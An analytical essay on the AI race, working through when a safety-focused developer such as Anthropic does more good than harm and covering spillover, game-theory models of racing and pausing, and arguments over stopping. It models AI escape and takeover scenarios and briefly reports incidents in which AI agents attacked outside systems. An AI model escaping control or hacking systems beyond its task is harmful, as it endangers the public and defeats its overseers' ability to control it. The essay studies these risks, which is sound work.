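The added risk is *q* × *s* × *T*, and the risk removed is *q* × *m*. Since *q* appears in both, it cancels, and without any influence on others the developer does more good than harm only if

*m* > *s* × *T*

With a 15-point margin and a 48-month wait, the developer breaks even if each lost month adds about 0.31 points of risk. If each lost month adds 0.5 points, the developer does net harm whatever its chance of being first, and the harm grows with that chance. At a 10% chance, it removes 1.5 points of risk and adds 2.4, and at 25% it removes 3.75 and adds 6.

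If the careful developer doesn't affect its rivals, its chance of winning cancels out, because the acceleration and the benefit both happen only in the futures where it finishes first. In the futures where a rival is first, that rival finishes on the same day as it would have anyway, so nobody loses any time.

The 48-month example is too pessimistic about a close race. If the careful developer wins, the time lost is the gap between its finish and the next developer's. With fixed monthly chances of finishing, that gap averages the full 48 months because the rivals never get any closer to finishing. Real rivals make progress, and first place has been changing every few weeks, so the winner is unlikely to finish four years ahead.

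The bell-curve method from earlier gives a more realistic gap. Suppose a careful developer expects to finish four months behind its only rival, and the difference between their finishing dates has a standard deviation of six months. The developer has about a 25% chance of being first, and when it is first, it wins by 3.6 months on average. Counting the cases where it finishes second, it brings the decisive system forward by an average of 0.9 months. At 0.5 points a month, that adds about 0.45 points of risk, compared with the 3.75 points the developer removes.

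On this calculation, a developer that leaves its rivals' pace unchanged passes the test easily if its margin is 15 points. With a margin of 5 points, it narrowly passes if a month of acceleration subtracts 1.3 points and fails if a month subtracts 2.1.

Some of the developer's staff and chips would probably have gone to rivals otherwise, which reduces the acceleration further. In the 48-month example, if three eighths of the developer's monthly chance of building the system is taken from its rivals, a developer with a 25% chance of being first brings the date forward by 7.5 months instead of 12. This is its break-even acceleration if each month offsets 0.5 points of the benefit.

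The asymmetry returns when the careful developer speeds up its rivals. It might publish a method they can use, show investors that a new kind of model is profitable, or release a product that frightens rivals into spending more. The decisive system then arrives sooner even if a rival builds it, so whether the developer does more good than harm depends on its chance of being first.

Suppose the spillover is three months and each month of acceleration adds 0.5 points of risk, for a total of 1.5 points in every future. If the developer wins by 3.6 months on average, haste adds another 1.8 points of risk in the futures where it wins, which reduces its 15-point margin to 13.2. The developer then needs at least an 11% chance of being first to offset the spillover, or 23% if the spillover is six months.

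A developer's influence on others, *b*, also matters more for a developer with a small chance of winning. In the 48-month example at 0.5 points a month, a developer that removes 1 point through influence does net good only if its chance of being first is below about 11%, because above that the extra haste outweighs the influence. Influence probably grows with a company's position, however, which weakens the argument for staying small and influential. Amodei calls this "a real tension" and says Anthropic has tried to navigate it for six years, with many mistakes.

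### What an extra competitor does to the race

The size of the spillover depends mostly on how rivals respond. In two economic models of this response, both published in 2026, a race with more competitors is faster and more dangerous.

*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda 2026) is a seminar summary of an earlier version of the University of Chicago model. In that version, firms finish at random times, and the chance of catastrophe depends on the ratio of speed to safety at whichever firm finishes first. Every firm suffers a large loss if there is a catastrophe; otherwise, the winner takes a prize. This is winner-only risk, but all the firms influence how the winner behaves.

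Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and find that adding firms still shifts those resources towards speed. So a careful developer can speed up the race even if all its engineers and chips come from rivals. The defence that "the money would have gone to OpenAI anyway" is incomplete, because that money might have bought more safety in a race with fewer firms.

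The model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from AGI. Above that number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an interview with UChicago Harris, Dziuda explained that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win. Careful developers often give much the same reason for entering.

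In this model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer. When there are few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms spend part of them on safety, but when there are too many firms, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A month of acceleration may therefore do little harm if it happens because every firm has more to spend on both speed and safety, but it does a lot if firms have all moved resources out of safety.

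The best theoretical support for a careful entrant comes from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that a cautious public project makes people better off in some conditions. A careful company could claim to be the private equivalent, but the comparison works only if the company really puts safety before speed, as the public project in the model does. A company that has to keep up with the frontier to pay its bills behaves more like another firm in the race.

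Gan models the effect of adding competitors. With two labs, each puts 11% of its computing power into capability research, takeoff lasts 27.7 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs, each puts in 50%, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the risk is 75%. With four or five labs, each puts in as much as the model allows, and the risk reaches 81%.

The third lab makes takeoff end 9.7 months earlier and adds 22 points of risk, mainly because it makes the other two hurry. Each lab now has one more rival for the commercial prize and considers itself responsible for a smaller share of the shared danger.

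All the labs in Gan's model are equally dangerous. If the third lab were instead perfectly safe, but the other two still raced as hard as they would against an ordinary competitor, the chance of catastrophe would be about 60%. With only two labs it is 53%, so even a perfectly safe third lab would increase the risk by making the other two race harder.

Gan does not make this calculation, which relies on the model's assumptions. The model assumes any-developer risk, meaning that a catastrophe can start at any lab, and it assumes that two labs would create as much total danger as three moving at the same pace. Gan also sets the market's reward for a head start so that three labs would race at 50%. If the reward were half as strong, they would race at only 8%, and the risk would be 49%. The comparison with two labs assumes that nobody else would have entered in the careful developer's place.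 If another company would have become the third lab anyway, the careful developer adds no competitor, and its safety is a clear gain.

### The case that acceleration outweighs everything

Critics of Anthropic think its founders sped up the field so much that nothing the company did later can make up for it. Their case begins earlier, at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. He argued that OpenAI should make its models larger as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would be ahead and have time to make them safe. Some colleagues preferred to go more gradually. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 soon after building it, and much of the time he had hoped for was lost.

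After GPT-3, researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers for the resources to build something similar, but the managers mostly held back until ChatGPT came out. Large Chinese investments also came after ChatGPT. On this account, the people who later founded Anthropic showed other developers which approach to take, then started another well-funded competitor. Critics guess that OpenAI's existence alone brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

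If the true figure were three years, and the decisive system arrived that much sooner, the added risk at 0.5 points a month would be 18 points. A careful developer with a 15-point margin could not offset that even if it were certain to be first. With a 25% chance of being first, it would break even only if each lost month added about 0.1 points of risk or less.

There are good reasons not to hold Anthropic responsible for all three years. The guess is about OpenAI, which had other researchers who believed in larger models. Amodei's work there might count against him personally, but it had already happened when Anthropic began, so founding or joining the company didn't cause it. A popular chatbot that arrives three years early doesn't necessarily bring the decisive system forward by three years, because later progress may depend on chip factories and power stations that take a long time to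 build. And if the lost months came well before takeoff, they may matter less than months lost closer to it.

The best evidence about Anthropic's own spillover in its early years is mixed. It trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the AI boom anyway. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the boom by a few months, so a company that cares about acceleration can avoid some of it. But the delay was short because a rival was close behind, so releasing first would also have done limited harm.

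The usual reply is that rivals would not have gone any slower. Amodei gives a version of this reply when he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers some theoretical support. In its model, a catastrophe hurts every competitor, so the loss cancels out of the condition that determines when each one deploys, and a larger catastrophe doesn't make anyone wait. If real rivals behave this way, a careful developer can't slow them by staying out and making the risks clear. But this result doesn't address the critics' complaint, which is about how rivals respond to competition rather than to danger.

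The labs in Gan's model respond to both the technology's danger and their competitors' restraint. If the market stopped rewarding a head start, they would slow their research to 0.33% in the 75% scenario and 5.2% in the 25% scenario, so they are more cautious when the technology is more dangerous. They also react when a competitor holds back a great deal. If one of three labs almost stops capability research, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Whether they react to a small change depends on the size of the prize, and with Gan's baseline numbers they don't.

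*Against racing to AGI* disputes the assumption behind the reply. People who favour racing tend to treat it as the best choice for each side whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A rival that reasoned this way would race at the same speed with or without the careful developer. The paper argues that racing is in neither side's interest. It also argues that racing provokes more racing, and if so, rivals are going fast partly because the careful developer is.

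Rivals can also be fast because they copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China's capabilities are about 4 to 8 months behind America's, but China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms Americans discovered, so they would progress more slowly without a leader to copy. This is evidence against the strongest form of the reply. It applies much less to any single company, because if Anthropic had never existed, Chinese companies could still have copied OpenAI and Google.

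A company like Anthropic has probably sped up its rivals somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much. The speedup doesn't need to be large to matter. The next table returns to the developer that has a 25% chance of being first and, when it is first, wins by an average of 3.6 months. Its own early finishes account for 0.9 months of its break-even acceleration. The rest is how much it can speed up its rivals before it does more harm than good, if it has no influence on their safety.

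| Cost of a lost month | Spillover it can afford with a 15-point margin | With a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 1.3 points | 2.0 months | Less than 0.1 months |
| 2.1 points | 0.9 months | None |

If a careful developer's margin over the company it displaces is about 5 points, and each lost month adds 0.5 points of risk, a spillover of two months is enough to cancel the benefit. Critics therefore don't need to show that the developer has sped up AI by years. Lowering everyone's risk by 1 point through research or law would offset two more months in that case, but less than one more month if time is as valuable as it is in either of Gan's scenarios.

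## When should a careful developer slow down or stop?

A developer that already exists can't take back the acceleration it has caused. It can only choose how fast to go from now on.

Suppose a careful developer expects to finish two months before its only rival, and the difference between their finishing dates has a standard deviation of six months. If it delays its work by one month, its chance of being first falls from 63% to 57%. The decisive system also arrives 0.6 months later on average, because the delay postpones it in the futures where the developer would have won. If each month that the system is postponed lowers risk by 0.5 percentage points, the later date lowers it by 0.3 points. The developer's lower chance of being first adds less risk than that if its safety margin is below 4.6 points, so in that case the delay reduces risk overall.

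The table shows the same calculation for other positions in the race, assuming that the rival doesn't react and that the developer gains nothing from the delay except the later date.

| Expected position | Chance of being first, before and after a one-month delay | Delay lowers risk if the margin is below (0.5 points a month) | The same at 1.3 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months behind | 25% → 20% | 2.3 points | 5.9 points |
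| Level | 50% → 43% | 3.5 points | 9.2 points |
| 2 months ahead | 63% → 57% | 4.6 points | 12.1 points |
| 12 months ahead | 98% → 97% | 46 points | Any margin |

A developer with a small safety margin has little reason to hurry, because the world loses little if a rival overtakes it. If the margin is about 5 points and the developer is two months ahead, slowing down does roughly as much good as harm when a month is worth 0.5 points, and clearly more good than harm when a month is worth 1.3. Any safety work the developer does in that month is an additional benefit.

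The figures are lowest for a developer that is behind, because its delay seldom changes when the decisive system is built. Stopping does much good only if the leader then slows down too.

### Stopping from behind

Suppose two developers are racing to build a system that will either give its owner complete control or escape and kill everyone. Either developer can pause to make escape less likely. If the laggard is going to lose whatever it does, it does better to lose to a leader that has had time to be careful. So it should stop, and prove to the leader that it has stopped. The leader then expects to win even if it slows down, so it also has reason to take the time to make escape less likely.

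For this to work, the laggard has to believe several things:

- It has almost no chance of catching up.
- The leader would use extra time to make its system safer.
- Losing to this leader is better than an AI takeover. (A laggard that thinks the leader is evil enough might disagree.)
- Coming second is worth little, so it gives up no valuable consolation prize by stopping.

The leader has to be able to verify that the laggard has stopped, and to stay ahead if the laggard starts again. It will want evidence that is hard to fake, such as idle data centres that its own inspectors can visit. With more than two developers, everyone behind the leader has to stop, which is much harder to arrange.

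Suppose the careful developer is ten months behind and so has about a 5% chance of being first. With a 15-point safety margin, stopping raises risk by 0.75 points. If each month that the leader slows down lowers risk by 0.5 points, the leader only has to slow down by a month and a half to offset this increase. But if the developer also lowers risk by 1 point through its influence on others, and would lose that influence by stopping, the leader has to slow down by three and a half months.

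If the second-place company drops out, the gain in the leader's safety depends on how far behind the third company is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, where every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety is proportional to its lead over the next team. If the second company is one month behind the leader and the third is four months behind, the second company's exit quadruples the lead and therefore the leader's safety, up to the maximum. If the third company is only a week behind the second, the exit achieves very little.

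Racing harder to make these conditions true would also be a mistake. A leader that races to make its rivals give up makes the world more dangerous in the meantime, and they might not give up.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

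By autumn 2026, Anthropic arguably met that description. It had the best safety grades in the industry and the top model on a leading index, and it had said it expected powerful AI by early 2027. OpenAI kept competing with it. Under the clause, OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and whether that rival is ahead, and a company can easily answer no to both when the lead changes every seven weeks.

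OpenAI's more recent statement is about its own systems instead. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, the company declared on November 30, 2026, that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to commit to the same. The declaration has no threshold, timeline or means of enforcement, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving way to anyone.

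### Using up a lead

A developer that is ahead can stop for a while without losing. Many people who want a careful company to win think it should get ahead and then use its lead to make the decisive system safe.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers such a plan from Anthropic's behaviour. On this reading, the company races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pauses to "burn its lead" on alignment research, and then finishes the intelligence explosion and gambles on a "pivotal act". A pivotal act is a use of powerful AI that permanently removes the danger, for instance by stopping anybody else from building an unsafe system. CA23 says the strategy is one of very few fully laid-out plans, and thinks it might even be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible. But CA23 considers it deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead seems likely to be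 less than a month.

Nobody can measure the lead that precisely, since the companies hide their best models from one another. Amodei's own estimate is only slightly more generous. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he told readers American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

By the estimates discussed earlier, an extra month doesn't reduce the risk much. In Gan's more dangerous scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 75%, an extra month of takeoff lowers it by about 2 percentage points. The best reply is that if AI systems were doing alignment research at ten times the human pace, the company could fit ten months of work into that month. But it would then depend on research by systems whose own alignment was in doubt, and it would have very little time to check their results.

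Pausing also becomes more expensive near the finish, because by then everyone has a better idea of who will win. Take a developer one month ahead of its only rival that spends the whole month on safety. If the standard deviation of the gap is still six months, its chance of being first falls from 57% to 50%, and a 5-point margin has to rise to about 5.7 points to make up for it. If the standard deviation has shrunk to one month, its chance falls from 84% to 50%, and the margin has to reach 8.4 points. (The later date softens both figures a little.)

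A company can use its lead only once. Anthropic used up much of its lead in the spring of 2026, when it held back Mythos so that others could repair their software and defend against cyberattacks. That was probably a good use of the time, but that time was no longer available for a later pause.

### Anthropic's pledges and delays

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Later versions loosened this commitment for cases where a rival was more careless.

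Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic no longer promises to stop when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interprets the change to mean that the company is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold before anyone else does, unless other developers have explicitly committed to hold back. Anthropic replaced the commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are published goals that it grades itself against.

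Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in Time magazine. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky also argued for the new version, and thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. Even Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and wants Anthropic to stop scaling up its models, called the old policy unworkable, given what the company is trying to do. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise.

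The table at the start of this section partly supports making a pause depend on a lead. A company that is twelve months ahead loses almost nothing by delaying, whatever its safety margin. But when the race is close, Kaplan's reasoning holds only if the margin is large. If Anthropic is only slightly safer than OpenAI, the world loses little when OpenAI overtakes it, so a pause is worthwhile even without a lead.

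Anthropic has slowed down twice since it dropped the promise. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if the company's progress on safety and security didn't satisfy him by January.

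Anthropic is using the time partly to make its models harder to steal. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, and Anthropic has postponed the general release of some advanced models.

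Suppose these six weeks delay everything the company does, and the company started two months ahead of one rival. Its chance of being first falls from 63% to 54%. With a 5-point margin, that adds about 0.45 points of risk. The later date lowers risk by about 0.4 points, at 0.5 points a month, so the safety work only has to widen the margin by 0.1 points to offset the rest. With a 15-point margin, it has to widen the margin by 1.7 points. The delay is therefore easiest to justify for people who think Anthropic is not much safer than its rivals.

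Anthropic is also trying out a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The company finished three internal models between July and October, so two weeks is roughly a third to a half of the time between models. The rule slows research by much less than that, because staff can keep using the previous model. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

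One objection is that outsiders can't check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety. It has not said that anyone will log how its staff use a new model during the 14 days.

Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed on October 26, in the registration document for its sale of shares, that it had decided to postpone pretraining for more than a month. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, Tech Trenches believes the company did postpone something. The delay was described in that document as a risk to investors and a month later as an example of leadership on safety.

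Outsiders could check such claims if Anthropic let them. METR's investigators learned roughly when the company trained several unreleased models, so an embedded evaluator could presumably confirm a start date or look at which jobs used a new model. Public confirmation matters beyond Anthropic's reputation because a rival has no reason to slow down in response to a pause it can't see.

### Would rivals stop too?

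Two recent game theory papers reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether fear of a catastrophe can stop a race.

The pessimistic paper is *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of each competitor's decision. Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that two developers can each deploy a system that has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first to deploy without causing a catastrophe wins a prize worth 10 and the other gets nothing. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 100.

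A developer that deploys first has a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 100 in a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −23. If it waits and its rival deploys, it gains nothing but faces the same risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −30. Deploying therefore leaves it better off by 7. The difference is still 7 if the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, since the payoffs become −293 and −300. Both developers would prefer that nobody deployed, which would leave them at zero, but neither can bring that about alone.

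The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which competitors rationally deploy at an expected loss. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. In the example, if the harm from a catastrophe were only 10, the first developer would have an expected gain of 4 from racing. Raising the harm to 100 turns that gain into an expected loss but doesn't slow any developer down.

The cancellation depends on both systems being equally dangerous. If the careful developer's risk is 15% and its rival's is 30%, the careful one can expect −6.5 by going first and −30 by waiting. In this case, the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger its reason to race. The careless developer can expect −23 by going first and −15 by letting the careful one win, so it should stand aside, much as OpenAI's Charter promised to. This rule is hard to apply because each company tends to believe that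 it is the careful one.

The paper's first remedy is private liability, which would make the developer that causes a disaster pay for it. Only the developer that deploys bears this cost, so it doesn't cancel out. In the two-player game, it has to reach twice the loss that a catastrophe inflicts on each player. Nobody can collect after an extinction, so liability would have to deter reckless deployment beforehand. The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, if the two developers split the 10 equally regardless of who finished first, neither would gain by hurrying.

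It also predicts that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, won't slow the race, because the winner still takes everything. The events of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their agents attacked outside systems, but the pauses were temporary.

Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. Their model has two states, and only racing carries the 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing at *W* = 1 and does as well as the winner at *W* = 0. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*, which can be far greater than 1.

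To see the effect of *W*, suppose two states are evenly matched and a state that races against a paused rival wins 80% of the time (an invented figure). If both pause and *W* is 1, each can expect 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect 80% of (0.85 − 0.15*C*), or 0.68 − 0.12*C*. Each state therefore keeps to the pause if *C* is above 1.5. A similar comparison shows when a state would pause even if its rival raced.

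| Winner's advantage | Both race | Each pauses only if the other does | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1 | *C* below 1.5 | *C* from 1.5 to 7.5 | *C* above 7.5 |
| *W* = 0.7 | *C* below 0.75 | *C* from 0.75 to about 5 | *C* above about 5 |

When losing is less painful, states agree to pause over a smaller danger. The three columns correspond to what Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. They also describe a fourth possibility, Subversion, which a careful leader has most reason to fear when it slows down. It can arise when states are not evenly matched. The frontrunner pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

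The papers differ mainly over what a pause achieves. In the pessimistic game, the rival is already going to deploy, so waiting leaves the world in just as much danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses and still wins has removed the risk posed by its own system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also distinguishes a race already under way from the earlier decision about whether to start one, when a large enough danger can keep both sides from racing. AI companies are well past that earlier decision, but they train a new model every few months and can reconsider each time, unlike the competitors in the pessimistic game, who deploy one system once.

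In both models, stopping together is hardest when the first system is decisive, because the loser then gets nothing. This is also when a careful developer's chance of being first matters most.

### Stopping alone

In late 2026 the writer Scott Alexander criticised a view he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he described it, companies worried about alignment must stop even if others will keep racing, their worried employees should quit whatever their role, and a worried country should restrict AI even if its competitors don't.

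Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He expects a large share of the good outcomes to come from muddling through without one, which he calls Plan C. Plan C goes best if the leading companies are full of people who take alignment seriously, and SURA would remove those people. He put the overall chance of doom at 25%, and thought a really good version of Plan C had at least a 90% chance of working.

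thezvi rejects the conclusion. In his reply he accepts that Plan C matters, given how uncertain everything is, and calls this Alexander's best point. He also accepts that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone worried about alignment followed it. But a few more resignations or one more company calling for a halt is a different matter, and he thinks these might help Plan C as well as Plan A. People who leave a major laboratory and raise the alarm get attention, as Coxon did. And thezvi refuses to accept "if I don't, someone else will" as an excuse for helping to build something that might kill everyone, though he allows that the benefits might at some point be large enough to justify it.

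A developer that stops gives up *q* × *m* and whatever part of *b* depends on staying at the frontier. In return, it stops speeding up AI development and may raise the chance of a global pause. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has a 30% chance of being first, that stopping gives the world two more months that each lower risk by 0.5 points, and that a global pause would lower risk by 20 points.

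| Safety margin (*m*) | Benefit without being first (*b*) | Risk removed by carrying on | How much stopping must raise the chance of a global pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 1 point | 5.5 points | 22.5 percentage points |
| 5 points | 1 point | 2.5 points | 7.5 percentage points |
| 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | Not at all |

Alexander's argument holds only if something like the top row is true, meaning that the careful developers have a good chance of being first and their care makes a large difference when they are. His estimates of the probability of doom don't establish that. They fall by about 15 points, from 25% to 10% or less, but that is the difference between an ordinary future and one in which Plan C goes really well, not the safety margin between one company and the company it displaces.

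In the same exchange, he is counting on a lead of 6 to 12 months, and Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment in that time. No American company is that far ahead of another. That is roughly America's lead over China, so the leading American companies would have to slow down together to use it. A careful company a few weeks ahead of the others could not use that lead alone.

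People who favour stopping need to show only that the safety margin is small or that the developer is unlikely to be first. Those who think alignment is nearly hopeless under present conditions have another argument. If a careless company's system would cause a catastrophe 95% of the time and a careful one's 90%, the margin is only 5 points. A global pause might remove far more than 20 points, so stopping could be justified even if it made a pause only slightly more likely. thezvi respects this view but isn't fully convinced by it. A large *b* is the hardest objection for people who favour stopping to answer, because influence over rivals and laws can justify staying even with a small margin.

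An individual employee has a much smaller effect. If the safety margin is 5 points, a researcher who raises a careful company's chance of being first by a tenth of a percentage point removes 0.005 points of risk. If a global pause is again worth 20 points, resigning does more good than staying if it raises the chance of a pause by more than 1 in 4,000. A well-known researcher who resigns in public might manage this, but someone who leaves quietly probably wouldn't. The person's role also matters, since the company loses safety when an alignment researcher leaves and speed when a capabilities researcher does.

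A developer has options short of stopping. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition, but he is confident that whoever does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, repeats Alexander's request that if Amodei thinks an indefinite pause would be desirable provided that all the relevant parties joined it, he should say so. Anthropic could make such a statement without losing any of its lead, and rivals and governments would learn that they had a partner.

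Amodei still opposes a pause, but he has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic wouldn't have to stop if it only compared its risk with a rival's. A developer with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 20-point margin over a rival with a 60% chance, which is normally an argument for carrying on. If Amodei means what he wrote, Anthropic has a limit on how dangerous its own system may be, however reckless its competitors are. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out that the limit had been reached.
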